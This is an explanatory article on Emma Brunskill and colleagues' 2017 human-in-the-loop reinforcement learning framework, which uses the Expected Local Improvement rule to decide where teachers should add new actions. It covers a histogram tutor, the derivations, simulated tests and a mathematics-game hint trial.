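# Emma Brunskill on human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning and where to add actions

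## A tutoring system limited by its lessons

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It suits problems where people can score the results but can't specify the right behaviour in advance, such as choosing which advertisement to show, what a spoken dialogue system should say next, or which hint to give a pupil who is stuck. People typically draw up a short list of possible actions before learning starts. The system learns to choose among them, so the list limits how well it can perform.

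*Where to Add Actions in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Mandel, Liu, Brunskill and Popović, 2017) proposed that the list of actions should grow while the system learns, and that the system should show people where a new action would help most. "Human in the loop" means that people contribute during learning, in this case by writing new actions. Travis Mandel worked at the University of Washington's Center for Game Science, Yun-En Liu at Enlearn in Seattle, and Zoran Popović at both. Emma Brunskill was at Carnegie Mellon University and moved to Stanford that year.

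### States, actions and rewards

Much of Brunskill's work concerns teaching. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023), she and her co-authors note that personal instruction is among the most effective kinds, but few schools can afford it for everyone. They present RL as a way to make tutoring software cheaper to develop and better at giving the right support at the right time.

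Suppose a program teaches people to read histograms, the bar charts that show how often values fall in each range, and a pupil has just given two wrong answers about where the centre of a distribution lies. That is the *state*, the situation as the system represents it when it chooses what to do next. A program that records only right and wrong answers puts a bored pupil in the same state as a confused one who gives the same answers.

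The *action space* is the set of actions available to the system. In the 2017 work each state has its own set, so the actions for the stuck pupil's state might be two hints and an extra exercise. The *outcome* is what happens next: the pupil answers correctly, answers wrongly or gives up. Each outcome has a *reward*, a number such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An *episode* is one run of limited length, here one pupil's session.

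A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The *value* of a state is the total reward expected from that state onward under the best policy for the current actions. Write p(o | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to outcome o, R(s, o) for the reward, T(s, o) for the next state, and A for the current actions. Then

V(s | A) = max over a in A(s) of Σₒ p(o | s, a) × [ R(s, o) + V(T(s, o) | A) ].

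For each available action, the formula averages over the possible outcomes, adding the immediate reward to the value of the pupil's next state. It then selects the action with the highest average. In a session of limited length, the value also depends on how many steps remain. Because a state's value depends on the values of the states that can follow it, a better hint late in a session can also raise the value of earlier states.

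Mandel and colleagues assume that the system has R and T but not p. It starts with the rule that a correct answer scores 1 and leads to the next question, but it can estimate how often each hint produces a correct answer only by giving the hint to pupils and counting the results.

Action sets stay small because the system has to try each action many times. Where a good simulator exists, a system can easily run millions of trials, but Brunskill notes in a statement of her research aims that education and medicine mostly lack such simulators and have little data. If designers supplied 1,000 candidate hints for one state and the system needed 30 trials of each, 30,000 pupils would have to reach that state. Large tutoring services do have data on something like this scale. Schmucker (2025) evaluated more than 43,000 assistance actions with data from one million students. Even so, those actions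 are a tiny part of all the text a tutor might show. So people use their judgement to write a handful of promising actions, which makes learning feasible but also limits what the system can learn.

### The histogram tutor

Brunskill's own group ran into that limit with its histogram tutor. In *Human-in-the-loop RL*, a spring lecture for Stanford's CS234, Brunskill (2017) used the tutor to motivate the question of where to add actions. The design and figures come from *Sample Efficient Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search* (Antonova, 2016), a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis whose committee Brunskill chaired. Rika Antonova, Joe Runde, Min Hyung Lee and Brunskill had presented parts of the project at a conference that year.

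The course covered eight skills, including reading the x axis and judging a distribution's centre, shape and spread, with multiple-choice activities for each. Antonova recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. They took a pre-test, and the study excluded anyone who finished it in under two minutes or scored 8 or more out of 13. The rest practised and then took a post-test.

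After each practice answer, the tutor decided whether to give another exercise on the skill or stop. *Sample Efficient Policy Search for Optimal Stopping Domains* (Goel, Dann and Brunskill, 2017) treats tutoring as an optimal stopping problem, like choosing when to buy an airline ticket. The histogram tutor's policy for each skill consisted of five numbers. Four described a simple model of the pupil: the chance of already knowing the skill, of learning it from one exercise, of guessing correctly without knowing it, and of answering incorrectly despite knowing it. From these and the pupil's answers, the tutor computed the probability that the pupil had mastered the skill. The fifth number was the probability above which practice stopped.

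Learning meant searching for the five numbers that brought the most reward. A common alternative is to fit the pupil model to past answers first and choose a threshold afterwards. Antonova searched for the whole policy directly, on the ground that the model which best predicts answers need not yield the policy that teaches best. The search method, Bayesian optimisation, builds a statistical estimate of how reward depends on the settings and uses it to pick the next setting to try. The reward for a skill was

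f = (pₛ + b) / √(tₛ + 1),

where pₛ is the post-test score on that skill, tₛ is the number of practice exercises given on it, and b is 1 if the pupil scored at least 0.7 on the whole post-test and 0 otherwise.

A baseline group of 19 participants received every activity. The tutor then learned from 30 participants and used the best policy it had found to teach 10 more. That policy matched or beat the baseline on seven of the eight skills. The score f rose from 0.35 to 0.71 on shape, from 0.75 to 0.87 on the centre, and from 0.16 to 0.50 on the skill that Antonova labels "hist." It stayed at 0.92 on spread and fell from 0.57 to 0.54 on the y axis. Antonova calls the results preliminary, which is fair given that the final group had only 10 people. The amount of practice is also in the denominator of f, so f can rise because pupils learn more or because they practise less. With unchanged test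 scores, cutting tₛ + 1 to about a tenth would be enough to raise f from 0.16 to 0.50.

In the lecture, Brunskill adds that the tutor stopped teaching some of the skills altogether during the search. She attributes this to the lessons. Practice on those skills had not improved post-test results, so the system had in effect learned that some of the content was inadequate and that it was best to skip it. Her slide gives the diagnosis as "Content (action space) insufficient to achieve goals". Under the formula, if exercises leave pₛ and b unchanged, each exercise lowers f, and three halve it. The tutor was therefore working as designed when it skipped those skills, because skipping was the best policy available given its lessons and reward.

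I would not, however, read the skipping alone as proof that the lessons were bad.

The reward also penalized practice heavily. Suppose a pupil would reach 0.7 overall in any case and would score 0.4 on one skill untaught. With no practice, f is 1.4. With three exercises that bring the pupil to a perfect score on the skill, f is 2 divided by 2, which is 1. Even an excellent short lesson therefore earns a lower reward for this pupil than no lesson. Brunskill's diagnosis therefore depends on the flat post-test scores, and her slides give neither those scores nor the names of the skills. The cause matters because better exercises would not fix a reward that penalizes practice too heavily.

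### Why more training does not help

Suppose, though, that the diagnosis is right and the system teaches one skill, tested by one question. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and each exercise given subtracts 0.05. Untaught pupils answer correctly 40% of the time, and the system's only exercise is confusing and leaves them at 40%. The expected reward per pupil is 0.40 without the exercise and 0.35 with it, so the best policy is to skip it. If someone wrote an exercise that brought pupils to 85%, giving it would yield 0.80 per pupil.

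Say the tutor gives the confusing exercise to 100 pupils, finds it useless and skips it from then on. Over its first 1,000 pupils it averages 0.395. Over 100,000 it averages 0.39995. Learning has gone almost perfectly, and the pupils get half of what they could have had. The shortfall after 1,000 pupils has two parts:

0.80 − 0.395 = (0.80 − 0.40) + (0.40 − 0.395).

The first bracket is the gap between the best possible action and the best available one, which no amount of experience with the old exercise can reduce. The second is the loss from not yet knowing which available action is best, and it shrinks towards zero with experience.

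Formal guarantees for RL have the same shape. Goel and colleagues prove that a system can estimate the value of every stopping policy in a given class to within an error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of full-length sessions of the order of

(Vₘₐₓ / ε)² × (d log H + log(1/δ)).

Here Vₘₐₓ bounds the total reward, H is the maximum length of a session and d measures how rich the class of policies is. Halving the error takes about four times as many sessions, and a richer class also requires more. With enough sessions, the learned policy is close to the best one in the class that people supplied, but the theorem does not establish how good that best policy is.

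Some evidence from human learners suggests that the choice of actions matters separately from the algorithm. Brunskill describes a comparison of flashcards with a chatbot for learning facts, in which both used the same algorithm to order the items. The chatbot's users recalled more, by about half a standard deviation. The ordering algorithm cannot explain this gain, though some of it may come from people practising more with the chatbot, since use was optional. Brunskill says that if designers can predict the best performance the current system could reach, they can decide whether to keep optimising it or change it.

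### Who does what in the 2017 framework

Designers already add new dialogue, advertisements and hints to systems that perform poorly, but they usually have to work out for themselves where to add them. Mandel and colleagues point out that choosing where requires knowledge of the subject, knowledge of machine learning and an understanding of large amounts of data. Few teachers have all three. In the framework, the system chooses where to add content and people write it.

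Every state starts with at least one action. An ordinary RL algorithm runs the episodes, choosing among the existing actions and improving its estimates of what they lead to. The action sets stay fixed until a person decides it is time to add an action. The state selector, a separate part of the system, then picks one state. The person writes an action for that state and may also add it to other states where it seems to fit. The algorithm tries the new action alongside the older ones and keeps using it only if the rewards are high enough.

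The system aims to maximize the sum of rewards over time, both by choosing good actions within an episode and by choosing good states in which to add new actions. Mandel and colleagues use an existing algorithm to choose actions and concentrate on choosing states. Their rule for this, Expected Local Improvement, scores each state by how much one more action there is likely to raise the state's value. The system has no advance information about how people come up with actions or how good the next one will be.

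The histogram tutor does not fit this scheme exactly. Its only formal actions were "another exercise" and "stop". The first did not specify which exercise, so the tutor's RL algorithm could learn that practice on a skill was useless but could not compare exercises. In the 2017 framework, each hint or exercise can be a separate action. A tutor with no good way to help pupils who have twice misjudged the centre of a distribution could then flag that state, and a teacher could write a new hint for it.

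Earlier systems asked people for other kinds of help. In imitation learning, a system requests demonstrations to copy. In Jeffery Clouse's 1996 work, a learning system asked a fallible trainer which existing action to take. Mandel and colleagues knew of only a little work in which people added actions, and none of it gave automatic guidance on where to add them. Brunskill says in her lecture that almost all work on changing action spaces had reacted to new actions when they arrived, whereas hers actively solicits them.

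The person decides when to add an action. Mandel and colleagues leave open how a system might advise on that timing, what a teacher should see on screen when a request arrives, and how tightly the system should constrain the form of the answer.

Brunskill describes a purpose broader than tutoring. She calls humans "invention machines" who can give a system new actions and new sensors, which would let it distinguish situations it had treated as the same. The system, in turn, helps people prioritise their effort. She thinks this gives designers systems that can "evolve beyond their original specification", because later versions are not limited to the states and actions of the first.

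## How the system chooses where to ask

When a person decides to add an action, the state selector has to pick one state from possibly dozens. Researchers had already devised rules for when a learning system should ask a person for help. Most of these rules concern advice about actions the system already has, and they can pick the wrong state when the system needs a new action.

### Why earlier rules do not fit

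Under Clouse's 1996 rule, the system asks its trainer for help when it is unsure what to do. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) explains that the system keeps a Q-value for each action in a state, which is its estimate of the total reward that will follow. If the Q-values in a state differ by less than a set threshold, the system asks, takes the action the trainer suggests and learns from the result as usual. This makes sense when the trainer can do the task fairly well and there are few actions. The Pac-Man game that Amir and colleagues used has at most four moves to choose from.

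Suppose a tutor has two hints for some state and has shown each to three pupils. That is too little data to tell which is better, so under Clouse's rule the tutor would request help. But one of the hints may already be excellent, and the tutor could find out by showing them to more pupils. Mandel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the existing actions is a reason to wait before adding another. Even after thousands of trials, close Q-values don't show how much a new hint could help. The difference between them is zero whether both hints work for 95% of pupils or both work for 20%, though a better hint could help many more pupils in the second case.

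Uncertainty is still a common trigger for asking. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that limited advice should go to states where the system is uncertain which action is best. Other researchers choose questions by what the answer would be worth. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, compared questions that maximize the expected gain in long-term value with questions that minimize uncertainty about the policy, and found that the first kind tended to be more valuable. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, explain why advice can be worth little where uncertainty is high and more where it is low. Every plausible estimate in an unfamiliar state may favour the same action, so advice changes nothing,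 while a small revision to the estimates in a familiar state may change the best choice.

The evidence that careful placement helps is weaker than the argument for it. Shihab and colleagues tested their value-based rule on two simulated tasks, with language models of two sizes as advisers. On one task, it raised the average return by about 0.03 over never asking, while making less than 3% of the calls needed to ask at every step. On the other, it made no measurable difference. When competing rules were given the same number of calls, theirs beat random placement in only one of the four combinations of task and adviser, and it never reliably beat a rule that used the calls early. Amir and colleagues also found no significant difference in Pac-Man between asking when uncertain and using up all the advice at the start. But both experiments had a fixed set of actions, so a system that got its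 advice in the wrong place could still find the right move by trial and error. A tutoring system with no good hint for a state can't do that, so misplaced effort should hurt it more.

Active imitation learning fits this problem poorly for a different reason. It only copies an expert, with no external reward to maximize, so it cannot discover that one of the expert's suggestions works better than another. Mandel and colleagues add that the leading method assumed a small action space and an expert who always gives the same answer in the same state.

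A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options gives the most reward, seems a closer match if each state is an option and each request a trial, but it has two flaws here. First, it returns to options that did well, whereas a state that has just received an excellent hint has little left to gain, so the next request should go elsewhere. Second, bandit algorithms typically learn an option's average reward, whereas a tutor can ignore all but its best hint. Suppose every hint that teachers write for one state works for 50% of pupils, while each hint for another is equally likely to work for 10% or 90%. Both states average 50%, but after five requests the second has at least one 90% hint with probability 31/32.

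Some researchers have let the set of actions grow. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, describe a decision maker who knows that undiscovered actions exist and can use a turn to "explore", which may reveal one. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), expert advice replaces random discovery and reveals relevant factors that the system had missed. According to the same paper, earlier methods using expert corrections assume the system can understand the expert without expanding its states or actions.

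### Local gain rather than global gain

Some actions are worth little until people have added others. For this reason, Mandel and colleagues reject the natural greedy rule for the state selector, which would be to request whichever action most raises the expected reward of a whole episode.

Suppose that 99% of pupils in a lesson's opening state finish with a reward of 5, and 1% go to a side state whose only exercise earns 2. The opening state is worth 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 2 = 4.97. If a teacher added an exercise worth 9 to the side state, this value would rise to 5.04, a gain of 0.07. If the teacher instead added an opening activity that sent every pupil to the side state, the gain would be zero, because the side state would still be worth 2. Both additions together would raise the opening state's value to 9. The greedy rule would choose neither whenever an addition in another state gave an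 immediate gain of 0.1.

Expected Local Improvement (ELI) measures the gain in value at the state that receives the action. The new exercise raises the side state's value by 7, so that state ranks high. Once the exercise is in place, a new opening activity could add up to 3.96 to the opening state's value, compared with at most 0.03 before, so the requests move there. Improvement works backwards, from states close to a reward to the states that lead to them.

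### From expected gain to a score

The derivation needs a model of the person who writes the actions. Mandel and colleagues assume that each state s has an unknown, fixed probability distribution pₛ over possible actions, and that each request draws one action from it independently of earlier requests, so the same action can come up more than once. This assumption suits a large pool of writers who never see each other's work. It suits a single teacher writing hints less well, since someone who has read three failed hints may write a better fourth or may have run out of ideas. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that experts who improve with practice violate the assumption. *Better Education Through Improved Reinforcement Learning*, Mandel's 2017 doctoral thesis, also describes an interface that shows writers some of the existing hints to prevent near-copies, which makes each new hint depend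 on the old ones.

Under this assumption, the expected gain from one more action x in state s is

ELI(s) = ∫ [ V(s | A, x) − V(s | A) ] pₛ(x) dx,

where V(s | A, x) is the state's value once x joins the current actions A. The integral averages the gain over everything the expert might write. If a new hint has a 70% chance of being no better than the old ones, a 20% chance of raising the value by 1 and a 10% chance of raising it by 5, the expected gain is 0.7. A useless hint counts as zero because the system can stop using it. The formula leaves out the cost to the pupils who have to try the hint first.

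The system knows neither pₛ nor the gains, so Mandel and colleagues replace the size of the gain with the largest it could be. Vmax(s) is the value the state would have if some action always produced the best possible outcome. The system can compute it from the rewards and next states it already knows. This gives an upper bound:

ELI(s) ≤ [ Vmax(s) − V(s | A) ] × P(the new action raises the value).

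If the state in the example is worth 4 and could be worth 10, the bound is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, well above the true 0.7. Mandel and colleagues accept the overestimate because an underestimate might lead the system to neglect a state with a lot of room for improvement. This approach is called optimism under uncertainty. The system treats what is poorly known as if it were good so that it will explore it.

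The bound also discards some useful information. ELI doesn't learn how much the expert's actions vary in effectiveness, so it gives the same score to a state where every hint works for 50% of pupils and a state where each hint works for either 10% or 90%, if their current values, ceilings and numbers of actions are the same. This contrast was also an argument against ordinary bandit methods.

Mandel and colleagues model the chance that a new action will beat the existing ones with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent beliefs about an unknown probability. They begin with two imaginary actions, one better than a given threshold and one worse. They then set the threshold at the value of the best existing action. None of the n existing actions exceeds it, so all n count as failures, and the distribution becomes Beta(1, n + 1). Its mean, 1/(n + 2), depends on the number of existing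 actions but not on their values.

That figure is slightly too low under its intended assumption. If n + 1 actions are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the newest has exactly a 1/(n + 1) chance of beating all the others. The Beta calculation in effect adds one imaginary failure. It gives 0.33 instead of 0.50 with one existing action and 0.17 instead of 0.20 with four, while with twenty the two nearly agree. The formula therefore underestimates the chance of improvement most in states with the fewest actions. Repeated hints lower the true chance, since a copy of an old hint improves nothing.

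The remaining unknown is V(s | A), the value of the existing actions. Mandel and colleagues estimate it optimistically too, and call the estimate V̂. They explain that this is consistent, even though a higher V̂ makes the possible improvement smaller, because the two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. If the system has received few actions for a state, it can learn what the expert can produce by requesting another. If it has barely tried the actions it has, it can learn what they are worth by trying them more, and a high V̂ postpones the request until it has done so.

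Putting the pieces together and adding over the time steps t of an episode gives

score(s) = Σₜ [ Vmax(s, t) − V̂(s, t) ] / (n + 2).

The state with the highest score gets the next request. The score sums the gaps across time steps because a state's value depends on how many steps remain. If a state with one action has gaps of 6, 4 and 2 at three time steps, its score is 12/3 = 4.

The final score is a heuristic and no longer an upper bound. Subtracting an overestimate of the current value can make it smaller than the true expected gain, and so can using the low estimate of the chance of improvement. A high score also does not show that a request is worth the teacher's time. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for language-model agents, which weigh the expected benefit of a question against the mental effort it demands of the user. The 2017 framework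 leaves this judgement to the person.

### A worked example

Take three states in a one-step problem where the best possible value is 10.

| State | Existing actions (n) | V̂ | Vmax − V̂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6/3 = 2.00 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8/6 = 1.33 |
| C | 1, barely tried | 9 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

B has the most room for improvement, but four actions have already failed to get it above 2, so A receives the request. If the teacher's new hint for A is useless, V̂ stays at 4, n rises to 2 and the score falls to 6/4 = 1.5. After a second useless hint, the score is 6/5 = 1.2 and B moves ahead. If the first new hint had been worth 9, A's score would have dropped to 1/4 = 0.25. These scores apply after pupils have tried the hint. While the hint is new, its optimistic estimate may push V̂ close to 10, moving A down the ranking until the results come in.

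C ranks last because its only action might be very good. If trials bring V̂ down to 2, the score rises to 8/3 = 2.67 and C moves to the top. The score can also be far below the true gain. If C's action really was worth 2 all along, and new hints were equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, another hint would have had an expected gain of 3.2, almost ten times C's original score.

An optimistic V̂ also makes the system less likely to request actions for states that pupils almost never reach. Mandel and colleagues see such requests as a danger of any local measure, and they rely on the high estimates for barely visited states to keep the scores there low. This effect weakens as data accumulate. If 1% of 10,000 pupils pass through a state, those 100 visits may be enough to establish that its only exercise is poor. The state can then score as high as one that every pupil passes through,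 because the score doesn't account for how many pupils would benefit.

### Five versions of the rule

Four of the versions Mandel and colleagues tested differ in how they calculate V̂, and the fifth estimates the chance of improvement differently.

- BOSS (Best of Sampled Set) comes from Asmuth, Li and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, and in ELI it means drawing ten plausible sets of outcome probabilities from the system's beliefs and keeping the one with the highest value.
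- MBIE (model-based interval estimation) takes the most favourable probabilities within a certain distance of the observed frequencies, and the distance shrinks as trials of the action accumulate.
- UCRL (upper confidence reinforcement learning) does the same with a wider margin, which also depends on the numbers of states, actions and episodes.
- Optimistic Thompson sampling draws a single plausible set of probabilities and draws again if its value is below the average expected under the system's beliefs.
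- ELI-Limit treats improvement as certain but caps the number of actions per state, and raises the cap once every visited state has reached it.

Mandel and colleagues prefer BOSS because it combines prior information with substantial optimism, and they use "ELI" without a suffix to mean this version. Its optimism fades as evidence comes in. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before any pupil has seen a hint, the highest of ten draws averages 0.91. After 40 successes in 100 trials, it averages about 0.48. Mandel's team uses ten draws because earlier experiments by Asmuth and colleagues did, and Mandel calls the lack of a clear way to set this number a significant downside.

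The margin in MBIE depends heavily on how many outcomes are possible. With O outcomes and N trials of an action, the probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by a total of

√( 2 log((2ᴼ − 2)/δ) / N ),

where δ is 0.05. With five outcomes and 100 trials this comes to 0.36. With 300 outcomes it comes to 2.05, and since two sets of probabilities can never differ by more than 2 in total, the estimate then ignores the data entirely. V̂ stays at its maximum and the score at zero, however badly the action has performed.

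### What the non-starving lemma guarantees

Vmax is based on the assumption that people could write an action that always brings the best outcome, so ELI can direct many requests to a state where nobody can. Suppose one state is at 4 out of 10 and no hint can raise it, while another is at 8 and could still improve. Their gaps are 6 and 2. Until the second state improves, the selector keeps their ELI scores roughly equal by requesting about three times as many actions for the first, so about three-quarters of the teacher's work can't help. The second state still receives requests, however, and Mandel and colleagues prove a general version of this property, which they call non-starving.

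The lemma has four main assumptions. First, the system starts with a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, that treats all outcomes alike and rules none out. Second, for a chosen tolerance ε, there is a number N such that once every state has received N actions, further actions raise any state's value by at most ε. Third, the true outcome probabilities for those first N actions are drawn at random from the system's prior, possibly restricted to some class of models. Fourth, in every state, at least two outcomes lead to the same next state but carry different rewards. Under these assumptions, as the number of actions added under ELI goes to infinity, the system eventually has actions whose best policy comes within ε of the best policy for the full set of actions. The expert need not draw actions independently from a fixed distribution.

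The proof is by contradiction. Suppose ELI stops choosing some state before that state has received the N actions it needs. Infinitely many actions must then go to at least one other state, whose score falls towards zero because n + 2 is in the denominator. The neglected state would eventually have the higher score and get a request, unless its own score also fell to zero. Its n has stopped growing, so its score could fall to zero only if V̂ approached Vmax. This would require that, for some action, the estimated probability of the worse of the two outcomes that lead to the same place fell to zero. If the system tries the action only finitely often, samples from its posterior continue to give that outcome some probability. If it tries the action infinitely often, the estimate approaches the true probability, which is above zero with certainty under the prior. In both cases the neglected state's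 score stays above zero, so ELI must eventually choose it again.

Mandel and colleagues call non-starvation "a fairly weak property" and point out that picking a random state every so often would also guarantee it, though performance would suffer somewhat. The lemma shows that good enough actions will eventually be available, but not how many requests that will take. With 100 states and an N of 50, bringing every state up to N takes 5,000 written actions even if none are wasted, and the lemma would still hold if N were a million.

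Halpern and colleagues analyse speed in their related model and find that it depends on the chance of discovering a new action. If that chance is too low, the decision maker may never learn to act near-optimally. If it is somewhat higher, learning is possible but may take exponential time. Polynomial time is enough only if the chance is higher still. For example, if each attempt has a constant 1% chance of finding the one missing action, discovery takes 100 attempts on average. If the chance is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, there is a 50% probability that the action is never found. The lemma excludes this second case by assuming that N actions are enough.

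## Tests with simulated experts and with real teachers

Mandel and colleagues ran simulations, with a program in place of the expert, to test whether a simpler rule could find good enough actions as quickly as ELI. Mandel then tried ELI with real experts and pupils in a mathematics game, as part of a dissertation that Brunskill and Popović co-chaired.

### Simulated experts

In every simulation, each state starts with one action. Every 20 episodes, the state selector picks a state and the simulated expert adds an action there. The standard expert picks this action at random from all those possible in that state. The learning algorithm is posterior sampling (PSRL), which samples one plausible model of the world, given its prior and the data so far, and acts optimally for that model. Mandel and colleagues compared ELI with two baselines. "Random" picks any visited state with equal probability,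 and "Frequency" picks states in proportion to how often the system has visited them. The results are cumulative rewards averaged over 1,000 runs, so they include the reward lost by trying bad actions.

Riverswim is a chain of six states with two possible actions each. Every version of ELI except UCRL beat both baselines. UCRL's wide margins kept its estimates of existing actions so high that it avoided any state without very many visits. MBIE did slightly better than BOSS, the standard version of ELI. Frequency did worse than Random because it kept requesting actions for frequently visited states that had no room for improvement.

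In Marblemaze, a grid of 36 states with four possible actions each, ELI beat Random by much more. The system had the locations of the goal and the pits, and a move had only five possible outcomes: a step in one of four directions or a collision with a wall. ELI could so focus on states that were likely to be on the best route. When Mandel and colleagues replaced the five outcomes with 96, one for each combination of reward and next state, its lead shrank but ELI still did well.

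The Large Action Task has 13 states, each with 2²⁰ (just over a million) possible actions. An action is a string of 20 bits, and its reward is the number of bits that match a hidden ideal string, minus 10. ELI clearly beat Random and did at least as well as the other rules. Frequency also beat Random on this task, since even frequently visited states rarely came close to their maximum value. MBIE did poorly because the task has 273 outcomes. With that many, its formula requires 97 trials of an action before the data affect the action's estimated value. A run of 500 episodes has 2,500 steps spread over about 38 actions, an average of 66 trials each.

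Mandel and colleagues varied the expert in the same task. One expert improved over time, with each new action equally likely to match the best one so far in that state or to beat it. This broke ELI's assumption of independent draws, but ELI still beat both baselines. Another, poor expert was less likely to suggest an action the higher its reward. A policy of picking actions at random did worse with this expert's suggestions, even when ELI chose where to add them. PSRL still did very well with this expert, especially when ELI chose where to request actions.

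The poor expert could help because PSRL can stop using bad actions. If nine actions are worth 1 and one is worth 9, picking at random earns 1.8 on average, while a learner that has found the best action earns 9 every time. The bad suggestions lower its reward only during the trials it needs to reject them, but in a classroom each of those trials gives a real pupil a bad hint.

### Hints for a mathematics game

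Riddle Books, from the Center for Game Science, teaches pupils in grades three to five to turn word problems into diagrams. For a story about two cats and a dog, the pupil draws a block for each number and a bracket for the total, then turns the diagram into an equation. Pupils never have to give the answer to the sum. A stuck pupil can press a button for a hint, but the built-in hints are generic, such as a reminder that the total is missing.

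Crowdworkers would have been a cheaper source of new hints. *Crowdsourcing Accurate and Creative Word Problems and Hints* (Chen, Mandel and colleagues, 2016) showed that better task design made crowdworkers' writing more accurate and creative. But according to *Let's Keep It Safe* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2019), experts still needed to filter and revise the hints extensively before the game could use them.

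For the final version of the trial, Mandel therefore used two education experts. One had a master's degree in education and had taught high school for six years, and the other had a doctorate in mathematics education and two years of experience. They wrote "hint questions", which the pupil answered with yes or no or by choosing one of three labels from the problem. The pupil had to answer correctly before returning to the level.

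The trial ran on two popular educational games websites, with three conditions:

- Control pupils received only the built-in hints.
- In the random condition, the system could also use expert hints written for randomly chosen situations.
- In the ELI condition, it could also use expert hints written for situations that ELI had chosen.

The game assigned new pupils to conditions at random. On each writing day, the experts wrote five hints for the random condition and five for ELI, without knowing which were which. The system updated its policies every night. All three conditions started with data from 616 earlier pupils who had seen only the built-in hints, as would happen if a developer added ELI to a game already in use.

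The reward was −1 if a pupil quit before mastering addition. A pupil who mastered it earned 1 minus 0.05 for each level needed. A second part of the game mixed addition and subtraction. Mastering it earned a further reward by the same formula, and quitting it carried no penalty. A pupil who needed four levels for the first part and six for the second would earn 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50.

To master addition, a pupil had to complete two of the last three levels with no hints and fewer than two mistakes. Because a level completed with a hint did not count, a hint could raise the reward only by keeping the pupil in the game or by teaching something that helped on a later level. This suits a game meant to teach, but it makes good hints hard to detect with little data.

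### Two changes to ELI

Each state in the trial consisted of the level, the type of diagram the pupil had drawn, the number of hint requests and the pupil's progress towards mastery. The experts wrote each hint for a combination of level and diagram type, so it applied to a group of states. With 14 levels and 39 diagram types, there were at most 546 groups. ELI scores single states, so Mandel had to decide how to combine the scores within a group. The numbers below are invented to show the three options.

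| Group | ELI scores of its states | Highest | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 1 | 6 | 8 | 2.7 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 12 | 4.0 |
| C | ten states at 1.5 | 1.5 | 15 | 1.5 |

The highest score would select A, although a hint for B could help in three states. The sum would select C, where the system would have to test the hint in ten states that barely need it. Mandel chose the average, which selects B. The average also has a weakness, because it counts a rarely visited state as much as an often visited one. A few low-scoring states with little data can lower the average enough that the system overlooks an often visited state that badly needs a better hint.

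The other change let the experts write in batches, which is more convenient than answering one request at a time. Running ELI five times in a row would usually produce the same top choice, so Mandel took the five highest-scoring groups. The random condition also used five different groups. But with a batch, the system must choose all five places before it has any results from the first new hint.

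### What went wrong in five earlier versions

The trial went through five versions before the final one. In the first, ELI kept selecting the same group of states, so Mandel changed the method to account for groups.

The second version began well but later requested hints for states that few pupils reached, and it never returned to a state it had already chosen. ELI's optimism was supposed to prevent the first problem by giving rarely visited states high estimated values. It failed because of the prior, the probabilities the system assigns to outcomes before it has any data. Most possible outcomes, such as a pupil asking for another hint with a different diagram, carried no reward. The prior gave these outcomes so much weight that even the best of ELI's ten draws was often not optimistic. Mandel changed the prior to put at least three-quarters of its weight on outcomes that carried a reward.

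In the third version, ELI chose well where to add hints. Its hints reached far more pupils than the randomly placed ones, and it returned to earlier states when appropriate. But pupils in the ELI condition earned about the same reward as the control group. Pupils in the random condition did slightly worse than both groups, although the hints reached almost none of them. The only explanation Mandel could find was that the added hints had made the game's files larger.

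For the fourth version, Mandel evened out the file sizes and let the experts highlight parts of the screen. All three conditions then performed about equally. Hints with highlights seemed to lower the immediate reward slightly, probably because they helped pupils through one problem without teaching them much. The fifth version introduced hint questions, and its rewards looked promising, but the hints were poorly written. A bug also made the system treat many pupils as if they would continue to the second part when their session had ended. Mandel fixed the bug and brought in the two more experienced experts.

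The first two versions failed because of where ELI placed its requests. In the third, the requests went to useful places, but the hints themselves made little difference. Hint questions, which pupils had to answer before continuing, seemed to help more. Mandel decided what kinds of action the experts could add, and they could not write such questions while the interface accepted only text.

### Results

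The final version began on 21 June 2017, when summer was already reducing the number of players. Mandel analysed only pupils who had pressed the hint button at least once in the tested levels. That left about 15 pupils per condition each weekday, or 75 a week. The experts wrote hints on three days, roughly a week apart, and added 15 to each of the two conditions.

Expert hints made up 34% of the hints shown in the ELI condition and 4% in the random condition. This is the trial's clearest result, and it supports the idea that placement matters. But random selection is easy to beat, because with up to 546 groups to choose from, its requests can easily go to places where hardly any pupil asks for help. Mandel did not include the Frequency baseline from the simulations, which might also have reached many pupils by sending requests to the busiest states.

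The system starts with optimistic estimates of new hints and tries them widely at first, so a high share of expert hints does not show that they were good. Under ELI, this share peaked and then fell between the second and third additions. Mandel takes this as a sign that many of the hints were not useful, or at least had no clear benefit.

Total rewards were negative in both conditions, but the total in the ELI condition was 29% closer to zero than in the control. Mandel estimates that an improvement of this size could come from at least 15% more pupils mastering addition.

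The random condition finished between ELI and the control, which is a reason for caution. Since 96% of its hints were built-in, it should have performed almost the same as the control. If the benefit were proportional to the share of expert hints, ELI's 29% would imply an improvement of only about 3% for random selection. A larger gap would more likely reflect chance or some unnoticed difference between the conditions. In the third version, random selection finished below the control. Trying six versions also made it more likely that one would look good by chance.

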